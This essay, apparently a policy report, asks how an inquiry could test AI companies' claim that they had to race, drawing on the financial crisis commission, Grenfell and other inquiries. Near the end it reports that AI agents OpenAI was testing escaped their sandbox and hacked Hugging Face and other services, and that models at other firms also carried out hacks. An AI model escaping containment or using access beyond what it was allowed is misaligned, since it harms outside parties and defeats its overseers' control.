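Critics have long suspected that governments set up inquiries to make a problem go away. Stark (2019) traces the idea in political science to the 1930s. Inquiries take long enough to suit a leader who wants delay. British statutory inquiries that finished in the five years before the government's response took nearly five years on average. During the seven years of the Grenfell inquiry, Britain had five prime ministers, and seven ministers in turn ran the department responsible. An inquiry also gives a government a respectable reason to say nothing in the meantime. 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* (2025) quotes the Lords committee's observation that inquiries can appear to "freeze" both law and politics. Gordon Brown announced the Iraq inquiry less than a year before a general election was due, and it was never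 likely to report before the vote.

Blair, Ford and Bush all resisted the inquiries they faced, though they would have had reason to welcome them if they had wanted delay. McKee and colleagues found that victims and their families in Britain often campaign for an inquiry as a last resort, after other investigations have failed them. Critch told the Lords that delay often fails as a tactic, because publishing the report draws attention back to the issue.

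Governments can neglect an inquiry's recommendations without intending to. *Left on the shelf* (Stark, 2020) compared cases in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain to test the theory that political elites deliberately undermine inquiries, and found several other explanations for the neglect. Stark told the Lords that recommendations often lapse in busy departments, and that governments later forget reforms they did make.

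The charge therefore describes what inquiries do better than it explains why leaders create them. Even an inquiry that a leader opposed may not deliver its verdict until he has left power, as happened with Chilcot's inquiry and Blair's former colleagues. Publishing in stages would reduce this delay. The Church Committee released its findings on assassination five months before its final report, whereas Chilcot's panel published no findings until its whole report was ready.

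## Have inquiries reached companies that blamed competition?

The three main precedents all examined governments, whereas companies make many of the decisions in the AI race. Two other inquiries questioned private firms about harm they had helped to cause. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission investigated the crash of 2008, and a former head of Citigroup told it that his bank could not leave a risky market while its rivals stayed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry in London examined the companies whose products were on a tower block that burned in 2017, killing 72 people. Competition partly explains what at least one of those companies did, though they did not openly plead necessity.

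### A commission with power over banks

Congress created the financial commission in May 2009 through the *Fraud Enforcement and Recovery Act of 2009*. Democratic leaders, then in the majority, chose six of its ten members, and Republican leaders chose four. The commission could issue a subpoena if its chairman and vice-chairman, who had to come from different parties, agreed, or if a majority that included at least one Republican appointee voted for it. As with the 9/11 Commission, a federal court could enforce its subpoenas.

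The law listed 22 subjects to examine, including fraud, executive pay and reliance on risk models. It also required the commission to explain why each major financial institution had failed, or probably would have failed without exceptional government help. The 9/11 Commission had no comparable instruction to examine individual organisations. Government agencies had to hand over even confidential information, though President Obama reserved "any constitutional privilege" in a signing statement quoted in Emptywheel's *Obama looks forward on financial fraud too* (2009).

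The chairman, Phil Angelides, warned that the commission would compel firms to provide the information it wanted if they did not do so voluntarily. It apparently issued its first subpoena to the credit rating agency Moody's, according to Financial Planning. In June 2010 it subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, which had answered earlier requests with an estimated 2.5 billion pages, far more than the staff could read and enough that important documents can be hidden among the rest.

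The commission could also check a bank's account against its regulators' files. Its lawyer, while interviewing Citigroup's former chief executive Charles Prince, produced a confidential letter that the Federal Reserve had sent to Citigroup's board in April 2008. The Fed wrote that senior managers had let their drive for revenue growth "eclipse proper management of risk". The transcript, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), also shows that a chief executive may add little to such files. Citigroup had put its exposure to subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) at about $13 billion in October 2007 and at $55 billion a few weeks later. Prince said he could not recall how his finance chief had arrived at the lower figure, and his lawyers repeatedly told him not to guess.

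### "We're still dancing"

In July 2007, weeks before credit markets seized up, Prince described Citigroup's lending to heavily indebted companies, often for private equity buyouts. He said that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was still dancing. He therefore knew that the boom would end badly for somebody, but not when.

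The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission printed Prince's later explanation in *All In*, a chapter of its report. He said that private equity firms were driving very hard bargains and that it "was not credible for one institution to unilaterally back away" from lending. At a public hearing in April 2010 he compared a securities business to a baseball team, according to the NZ Herald. He meant that bankers, like players without contracts, could leave at any time, and would if the bank sat out the boom.

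Prince also told the commission that, because all the banks were regulated, he had "suggested" that "the regulators had an interest in tightening up lending standards" for these loans. The chapter does not give a date for the suggestion, name the regulators or record a reply. But Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary at the time, wrote in his memoir *On the Brink* (2010) that Prince asked him at a dinner in June 2007 whether the authorities could order the banks not to take such risks. Prince's account therefore has some support from a person with no obvious reason to help him.

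This defence was better than it sounded. If one bank refuses a loan and another makes it on the same terms, the financial system is no safer and the first bank loses a customer. A rule binding every bank would avoid both problems. Prince had noticed this before the crash and raised it with someone who might have acted.

Even so, the defence shows only that leaving would have harmed Citigroup. Prince spoke of losing credibility and staff, but did not say that the bank would have collapsed. It could also have made fewer loans or demanded better terms without leaving altogether. Citigroup was evidently able to refuse some business that others wanted. Prince told the commission's lawyer that he had turned down a deal with Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, and had directed his consumer finance staff not to make certain low-quality loans.

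There is also evidence that Citigroup's managers misjudged the danger. According to minutes of a 2007 meeting of bank supervisors, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used at the April hearing, senior management "did not fully appreciate" the market risk of the loans waiting to be sold on. A leader who underestimates a risk has not properly weighed it against the disadvantages of stopping, whatever his rivals are doing.

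The losses that led Prince to resign in November 2007 came from a different business than the one he meant in his remark about dancing, though people often quote that remark to explain Citigroup's downfall. Citigroup held large amounts of securities built from subprime mortgages, in slices so senior that rating agencies considered them almost free of risk. In a single weekend, the expected loss rose from a few hundred million dollars to $8 billion. Prince pleaded ignorance rather than necessity, and did not blame competition for these holdings. He said he had not known about them in 2006 or early 2007, that people "17 levels below" him had decided to keep them, and that regulators with offices inside the bank had missed the danger too. He thought that if he had ordered his traders to sell in the spring of 2007, he "would have sounded like a lunatic".

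### Would regulators have restrained everyone?

The commission's evidence on mortgages suggests that Prince's remedy would have been hard to carry out. When American regulators drafted guidance on risky mortgages, the industry attacked it immediately. The American Bankers Association complained that the draft exaggerated the risk, and one regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, helped to delay it by almost a year. Regulators faced competitive pressure too, much as Prince had. Susan Bies, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said there was real concern that tightening rules for the Fed's banks would favour mortgage lenders outside its control. Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after noting in an internal paper that the office's inspections were less intrusive.

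All of this concerned mortgages rather than buyout loans, so it doesn't show that Prince was insincere. But it does mean an inquiry should compare a company's private requests for restraint with its lobbying and with what its trade association said when regulators proposed a rule. The same comparison would be useful in judging AI companies that ask governments to slow them all down together.

### How the commission treated the defence

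At the hearing, Bill Thomas, the Republican vice-chairman, compared Prince to a lemming, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Credit Writedowns' *Citigroup’s Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent* (2010). But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report did not rule on whether one bank could have withdrawn. The chapter that quotes Prince's explanation moves straight on to the collapse of the loan market. The commission rejected the view that nobody could have foreseen or avoided the crisis, but only in its general conclusions. There it blamed "human action and inaction" and said that financial leaders had ignored warnings.

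The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's account of Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, is more useful for judging necessity because it records the company's options. In 2005 Thomas Lund, a senior executive, told colleagues that the company faced "two stark choices": keep its lending standards and lose business, or follow the market into riskier loans. Lund said that the board decided to keep its standards for the time being while preparing to compete. According to the commission, internal reports show that Fannie Mae was already buying more of the riskier loans by that September. Someone who tells a company that it has no choice may also have a financial interest in its decision. Citibank had advised Fannie Mae that standing still was not an option, but Citibank was its second-largest seller of mortgages and would gain if Fannie Mae bought more.

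The record shows that Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's rival, dismissed its chief risk officer partly because he had warned about relaxing standards. Freddie Mac's chief executive later admitted that he had foreseen the market better than most.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report on 27 January 2011, about six weeks after its deadline. In the *FCIC Press Conference Transcript* (2011), its representatives said they had documented cases in which leaders failed to act on "smoldering threats". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*, the report named companies and executives, and criticized Goldman Sachs's leaders and Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide especially harshly. Mozilo had told the commission that a "gold rush" mentality took over the country and he got swept up in it.

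Only the six Democrats endorsed the conclusions, as KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011) noted. Three Republicans, including Thomas, objected that the majority's explanation was too broad. The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, wrote separately and blamed government housing policy. The dissents fill 126 of the official edition's 662 pages, according to FDLP's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*. The 9/11 Commission, which stayed united, had avoided naming culprits. This commission named them, but its members also disagreed about economics, so the naming was probably not the main cause of the party split.

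Congress had required the commission to refer to prosecutors anyone who might have broken the law, though joining rivals in a foolish market is not normally a crime. The commission made 11 referrals, which became public when the National Archives opened the commission's records in 2016. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that year that none of the nine people concerned had been convicted.

### Grenfell and the manufacturers

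The Grenfell Tower Inquiry was a British statutory inquiry led by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge. It usually first asked a company in writing for documents and statements. If the company refused, he could order it to provide them under the Inquiries Act 2005, and anyone who disobeyed without a reasonable excuse committed an offence. The inquiry collected hundreds of thousands of documents, including manufacturers' emails and fire-test results.

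Getting people to talk about these documents was harder because the police were also investigating the fire. Early in 2020, witnesses from firms involved in refurbishing the tower indicated that they would refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. At Moore-Bick's request, the attorney general undertook in February that prosecutors would not use a witness's oral evidence against that witness, except in a case about lying to the inquiry. Many survivors and bereaved relatives were angry. But the undertaking gave nobody immunity, and prosecutors could still use the companies' existing emails and test reports. The inquiry gave up little, since the witnesses would probably have refused to answer without the undertaking.

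The inquiry had no such solution for witnesses abroad. The French subsidiary of Arconic, an American company, had made the tower's cladding panels, which had a flammable polyethylene core. Several current and former employees refused to testify, citing a 1968 French law that restricts disclosing commercial information for foreign proceedings. French courts had rarely enforced the law, but the inquiry could not compel anyone outside the United Kingdom to testify. The subsidiary's president eventually gave evidence in 2021. Three others did not, including Claude Wehrle, a technical manager who had warned colleagues about how the panels behaved in a fire. The inquiry already had his emails and could still discuss them in public.

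In its final report of September 2024, the inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. It found that Arconic had deliberately concealed from the market how dangerous its panels were when folded into the box-like shape used on the tower. Kingspan had for years made false claims about the fire testing of its insulation, a small amount of which was on the building. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, had added fire-resisting boards to a test rig so that its product would pass, then did not mention them in its marketing.

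Competition helps to explain what Celotex did. Kingspan dominated the market for insulation on tall buildings, and the inquiry found that Celotex cheated to break into it. In 2013 a young Celotex employee had emailed colleagues to ask whether the product realistically shouldn't be used behind most cladding, because it would burn. The obvious alternative was to stay out of that market.

Arconic denied concealing information or selling an unsafe product. Kingspan admitted serious past failings but said these had not caused the fire. The report appeared more than seven years after the fire, and at that time prosecutors did not expect to decide on criminal charges before the end of 2026.

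### What companies and governments can withhold

Companies and governments rely on different grounds for keeping evidence from an inquiry. The table describes the usual position in Britain and the United States, though the details depend on the law that creates the inquiry.

| Ground | Who relies on it | Usual effect on an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade secrets** | Companies | Limits publication more than access |
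| **Legal advice** | Mostly companies, though governments can claim it too | Can keep a document from the inquiry altogether, unless the client waives the protection |
| **Self-incrimination** | Individuals; also companies in Britain, but not in the United States | Stops answers, unless prosecutors promise not to use them |
| **Foreign law** | Companies and staff abroad | Can keep witnesses and records out of reach |
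| **Classification** | Governments | Limits who may read a document and whether anyone may publish it |
| **Executive privilege** | US presidents | Can block access until the two sides bargain or a court rules |

In principle, an inquiry is in a stronger position against a company than against a government. If a bank claims that a document is protected, a court can decide whether it is right. A government often decides for itself what is too secret to publish, as the Cabinet Secretary did with Blair's notes to Bush. But governments can be more willing to release legal advice. Britain let Chilcot's panel publish the attorney general's advice on the Iraq war, which a company facing lawsuits would rarely agree to. A company can also involve its lawyers in sensitive discussions, which may give the best evidence about a decision the strongest legal protection.

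### Excuse, explanation or aggravation?

Competition partly explains Citigroup's buyout lending, and Prince's appeal to the authorities counts in his favour. But competition does not excuse the lending, because Prince never showed that Citigroup had to do so much of it. Competition also has little bearing on the mortgage securities that did the worst damage. At Fannie Mae, competition explains why managers wanted to lower their standards, but the company's papers show that the managers saw an alternative.

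At Grenfell, competition made the manufacturers' conduct worse. Celotex's rival was already misleading customers, and Celotex did the same when it could have exposed the practice. A manufacturer that hides a fire risk takes sales from competitors that report theirs honestly, so each deception puts more pressure on other firms to deceive.

The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Prince's explanation was about losing business and staff. He did not argue that the world would be safer with Citigroup in the market than with a more reckless bank in its place. Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian states. American banks also answered to American regulators, who could in principle have restrained them all, while American and Chinese AI companies share no regulator. Both inquiries began after a disaster, so investigators could work back from a bank's losses or a burned building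 to the decisions behind them. An inquiry into a decision in the AI race might have to judge a risk that has not yet caused harm.

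## How could an inquiry test the claim that AI companies had to race?

Unlike Charles Prince, AI executives say that the world would be less safe if they left the race. That claim is too broad to test as a whole, but it rests on four premises, and company or government leaders stated each one in 2025 or 2026.

1. **Powerful AI is coming whatever any one developer does.** Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, described humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". In a line that Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable".
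2. **If we held back, a worse actor would lead.** Amodei wrote in the same essay that China had "hands down the clearest path" to an AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* reported. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins".
3. **Having us at the front improves the outcome.** In November 2026 Amodei described the idea behind Anthropic as reducing the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. Trump has a national version. He suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.
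4. **Slowing down alone would not help.** In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company warned that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Vice-President JD Vance raised the same worry about countries in a May 2025 interview, asking whether China would pause if the United States did.

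These statements differ on who the "worse actor" is. In Amodei's essay it is mainly the Chinese government, but in Anthropic's policy it is any developer with weak protections, which could be another American company. Evidence that China was far behind would weaken the essay's argument but not the policy's. An inquiry should therefore make everyone who uses the argument specify which rival they meant.

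Trump relies on less of the argument than the companies do, because he denies the danger and so has little harm to justify. He told reporters that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". Companies that say the danger could be catastrophic need all four of the argument's premises.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter (Willison, 2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if that ever became necessary,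 but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. A company in that position should welcome a rule that binds its rivals and itself. If its lobbyists resist such a rule, as the mortgage industry's did, the company may want to win, or it may doubt that its rivals would obey.

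OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. According to Axios, he said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A company can therefore pause alone for a short time, but the episode does not show whether a longer pause would make the world safer.

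On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. But he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

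Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, treated Amodei's call to slow AI development as a reversal, because in January he had thought that autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. His position did change, but by less than this suggests, since in January he already saw a path to "a slight moderation" in AI development. In September he also gave a different reason for having opposed a pause in 2023, which was that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. An inquiry would need forecasts of rivals' progress to test the claim about autocracies, and the safety research plans of the time to test the claim about weak models.

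Trump rejected the call the next day. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A company may slow down on its own, as Sacks said, but Amodei claims that a lone slowdown would achieve too little. He added that some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. An inquiry could find out whether any company had asked for that support before September 2026, and what answer it got.

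### What would count for or against each premise?

Each premise corresponds to one of the five questions set out at the start.

| Premise | Question | A finding that would support it | A finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is coming anyway** | Was action needed then? | Rivals were close to the same capability and had the means to reach it | The company expected to stay ahead for longer than the safeguard would have delayed it |
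| **A worse actor would lead** | Was the threat real and fairly stated? | Private estimates of the rival matched the public warnings | Analysts thought the rival further behind, or less dangerous, than the company said |
| **Our lead improves the outcome** | Could the act achieve its aim? | Rivals adopted costly safeguards because of the company's example | Rivals copied only cheap practices and sped up after its releases |
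| **Slowing alone would not help** | Were alternatives tried? | The company sought joint limits and others refused | It never asked, or lobbied against rules that would have bound everyone |

Even if a company was right about all four premises, that would not settle the fifth question, whether it foresaw the harm and limited it. It could still have cut its safety testing more than competition required.

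Critics dispute the first premise, saying that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that regulation changes what companies find profitable, and therefore which uses of a technology develop. An inquiry doesn't need to settle whether powerful AI will arrive eventually, because race decisions concern particular models and dates. A company that released a model in March has to justify releasing it then.

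On the second premise, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. An inquiry could find out whether the company had ever tried to answer these questions before relying on the danger to justify a risk, although it could not discover what China would do with a lead it does not have.

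Much of the evidence about rivals will be inconclusive, so the result may depend on who has to prove what. Harlan Stewart, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that Anthropic had reversed its own burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should assume that the dangers might be severe unless it had sufficient evidence that they were not. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In an inquiry, the burden should fall mainly on the company, because it is using the claim to justify putting other people at risk. But requiring it to prove what a foreign rival would have done would defeat even an honest claim, so the company should instead have to show that it had good grounds for the claim at the time.

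### How earlier investigators tested what would have happened

American scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1943 the US Army set up a mission, code-named Alsos, to learn how far the Germans had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944 the team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German nuclear physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. The following spring the team reached the Germans' last experimental reactor, at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved in December 1942.

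The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. But British intelligence concluded early in 1944 that Germany was not working on a bomb on a large scale, and the American project continued even after German papers found in Strasbourg supported that conclusion. Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who examined the papers, later recalled telling an army officer that the United States would now not need to use its bomb. The officer answered that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost none of his colleagues did. An inquiry into a race should therefore ask when its leaders last checked how close their rivals were, and whether they would have acted differently had they found those rivals further behind.

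Goudsmit could read German papers because Allied troops had captured the city where they were kept. An AI inquiry could not search a Chinese laboratory, so it would learn more about what American companies believed than about whether they were right. It could partly fill this gap by testing the models Chinese companies release openly, although these may not be their best.

The Senate Intelligence Committee tested whether the CIA's harsh interrogations after the 9/11 attacks had achieved what their defenders claimed. CIA officials had justified the interrogations by saying that they produced otherwise unavailable intelligence that saved lives. The committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of records and chose 20 of the successes that the agency had cited most often or most prominently. For each, they worked out what the CIA had learned, from whom and when. The committee reported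 in a summary published in December 2014 that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects. Some of the successes had nothing to do with what detainees said during or after harsh interrogation. In the rest, the government already had the information from another source, or the detainee had supplied it before the harsh treatment began.

One of the 20 was the search for the courier who led the CIA to Osama bin Laden. The committee found that Hassan Ghul, the detainee who gave the most accurate information about the courier, did so before the CIA used harsh methods on him. The CIA replied that Ghul became more specific afterwards, and that other detainees' lies about the courier had helped show how important he was. In its formal response to the study, the agency admitted that some of its statements had been imprecise but maintained that the programme as a whole had produced unique and valuable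 intelligence. Its director, John Brennan, said in 2014 that nobody could know whether the harsh methods had caused detainees to give useful information.

Brennan's point is serious, because a detainee who talked after harsh treatment might have talked without it. But it also undermines the CIA's original defence. If nobody could know whether the methods produced the intelligence, the CIA could not have known this when it assured officials that it would not have got the intelligence without them. The study also had weaknesses. Its staff relied on documents and on interviews by others rather than interviewing the CIA officers involved, and most of the committee's Republicans rejected its conclusions.

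The same method would suit the third premise. An inquiry could list the improvements that a company credits to being at the front, then check whether rivals adopted each one after the company did, and why. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks after Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. The order of events fits Amodei's account, but an inquiry would need the rivals' own discussions to determine whether they were following Anthropic or responding to governments.

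In November 2025 Baroness Hallett, the chair of Britain's Covid inquiry, reported that if the government had imposed the first lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, about 23,000, or 48 per cent, fewer people would have died in England in the first wave. The figure came from a model, which had to assume how quickly the virus was spreading and how much the lockdown changed behaviour. A model that researchers at Imperial College London published in 2021 had produced almost the same central estimate, but with a range of roughly 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved.

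Critics objected that many people had begun to stay at home before the law required it, so the model might attribute to the lockdown a fall that was already under way. The statistician Simon Wood had earlier argued from daily death records that new fatal infections were probably declining before 23 March. The figure also covers only deaths up to the summer of 2020, and doesn't show how many of those people would have caught the virus in a later wave. Even so, the modellers had detailed records of infections and deaths. An AI inquiry might reasonably estimate how many months a safeguard would have delayed a company, but any estimate of the lives at stake would be largely guesswork, because nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

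### When a company helps to create the necessity

Hallett accepted that by 23 March 2020 a lockdown was justified. But she found that ministers had put themselves in that position by failing to act earlier, and that stricter measures sooner might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary. So a leader can be right that no acceptable alternative remains and still be responsible for the lack of one.

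An AI company could be in the same position. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careless company working alone would build powerful AI with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A careful company joins the race and takes the lead, and its better methods cut the chance to 6 per cent. But competition between the two brings the technology forward by two years, and the lost research time adds 5 percentage points. The total is now 11 per cent, so joining made catastrophe slightly more likely. If the careful company then drops out and the careless one keeps up the pace, the chance rises to 15 per cent, so the careful company is right to stay even though it was wrong to join.

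The result depends on invented numbers. If the lost time added only 3 percentage points, the total would be 9 per cent and joining would have been right. If the careless company slowed down once its competitor had gone, leaving might be better than staying. But the example shows why an inquiry should examine the decision to enter the race separately from each later decision to continue. Otherwise a company could use a necessity it had created to justify everything it did afterwards.

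Amodei grants that being ahead accelerates the field but replies that the benefits outweigh this harm, because a leading company can show that responsible practices work and use them to attract staff, which pushes rivals to match them. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If, as he argues about 2023, researchers could have done little with extra time when models were weak, then speeding up the field in those years did less harm than it would now. But he also thinks that an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own account any acceleration Anthropic causes now takes away valuable time.

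His reply also raises a problem for the fourth premise. If a leading company has enough influence to make its rivals safer, it might also slow some of them down by slowing down itself. If it lacks that influence, its lead may do less good than it claims. Both premises can still be true, because a rival may copy a safety practice that takes little time or money and helps with recruitment, but refuse to give up months of progress. A company that relies on both premises should be able to show which practices its rivals copied and how much time and money those practices took.

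### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule required the company to stop once a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain the model was safe. The new version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It kept its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments".

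Anthropic relaxed a safeguard and gave its rivals' likely behaviour as the reason, so this was a race decision. The company described a collective action problem in which a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research while less careful ones went ahead. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason that has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one.

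Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous, and treated the change as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the changes inside Anthropic, wrote the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter on it recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. A third pointed to the money Amodei stood to make when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Karpf also notes that the company was preparing for this sale. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove the company's.

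Karnofsky admitted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he said he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that his own earlier writing had suggested escape clauses for a company whose rivals would not cooperate. He had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. He also thought political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped.

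The old policy was also less absolute than this dispute suggests. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, though it now describes the policy as a commitment that took no account of what other developers did. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that the situation it had feared "has not yet arisen".

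An inquiry could put the five questions to the decision as follows:

- **Threat.** Which developers did Anthropic expect to race ahead with weak protections, and did its private assessments of them support what it wrote?
- **Timing.** Was any of its models close to a threshold that would have forced a pause? If so, the company removed the rule just as it was about to apply. If not, why could the change not wait?
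- **Alternatives.** Why was the existing escape clause not enough? Did Anthropic ask its rivals to make the same pledge, or ask a government to impose one on all of them?
- **Aim.** Did the new reports and goals make its models safer or its rivals more careful? Did any rival relax its own rules afterwards?
- **Harm.** Did employees or directors warn about the effects, and what did the company do in response? Had the old incentive ever led it to delay declaring that a model had reached a threshold?

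The public record is not enough to answer any of these questions fully. Anthropic admitted that it acted before the danger arose, so no emergency forced the change that month, but this does not show that the change was wrong. A company that waits until keeping a promise is about to hurt it will look worse when it breaks the promise, and may decide less carefully. An inquiry could resolve the dispute over what Anthropic had promised more easily than the question of what would have happened otherwise, because it could question the employees who described the policy as binding and the people who relied on what they said. It would also need to establish which rules applied at the time of each later decision, since Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

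## Who can investigate frontier AI companies now?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed later that month that its models were responsible. About 700 agents took part, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, and OpenAI later said they had also got into accounts on four other online services. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, accuses OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew the agents were misbehaving. However, METR, a research organisation that examined the breach, did not determine when the company found out. Models at Anthropic and Meta have also carried out hacks. Most current official investigations respond to these incidents, so they focus mainly on what went wrong and who was harmed.

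### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, began looking into AI companies in the summer. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents, answers or testimony, similar to subpoenas. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. By late October the FTC had also demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic and other companies it did not name, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

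Legally, the FTC has to decide whether a company has deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. Training a more powerful model because a rival is about to do so is not in itself deceptive or unfair. The agency could still come close to examining a decision driven by the race, because it has also asked for marketing materials. Suppose a company sold its products partly on safety promises, but its internal papers show that managers had already decided to relax those promises to keep up with competitors. Its customers might then have a complaint. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is an obvious candidate for such a complaint, but there is no public sign that the FTC is pursuing it.

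The president appoints the FTC's commissioners with the Senate's approval. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House task force on AI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as apparently more interested in keeping American industry ahead than in regulating it. The FTC may still be tough on individual companies, but it is badly placed to ask whether the government has exaggerated the need to race.

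The FTC does not have to publish what the companies hand over. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency has not said whether it has found any violation or what action might follow. If it closes the case, the public may learn almost nothing. If it sues or settles, it will publish its allegations, but these will cover only conduct that the law forbids.

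The FTC can also study companies without suspecting them of breaking the law, a power that would suit the subject better. In 2024 it used this power to study partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, and its staff published a report in January 2025. A similar study could describe how competition affects decisions about safety, but the FTC has not announced one.

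State governments are acting separately. In mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for alleged breaches of consumer protection law. They can obtain internal documents through the courts. Some of these would become public at a trial, but a settlement might keep them private.

### Congress before the midterm elections

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 9 September to announce an investigation. His letter included 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. He wanted records of OpenAI's policies on rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that he also wanted a list of every time since the company's founding that its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

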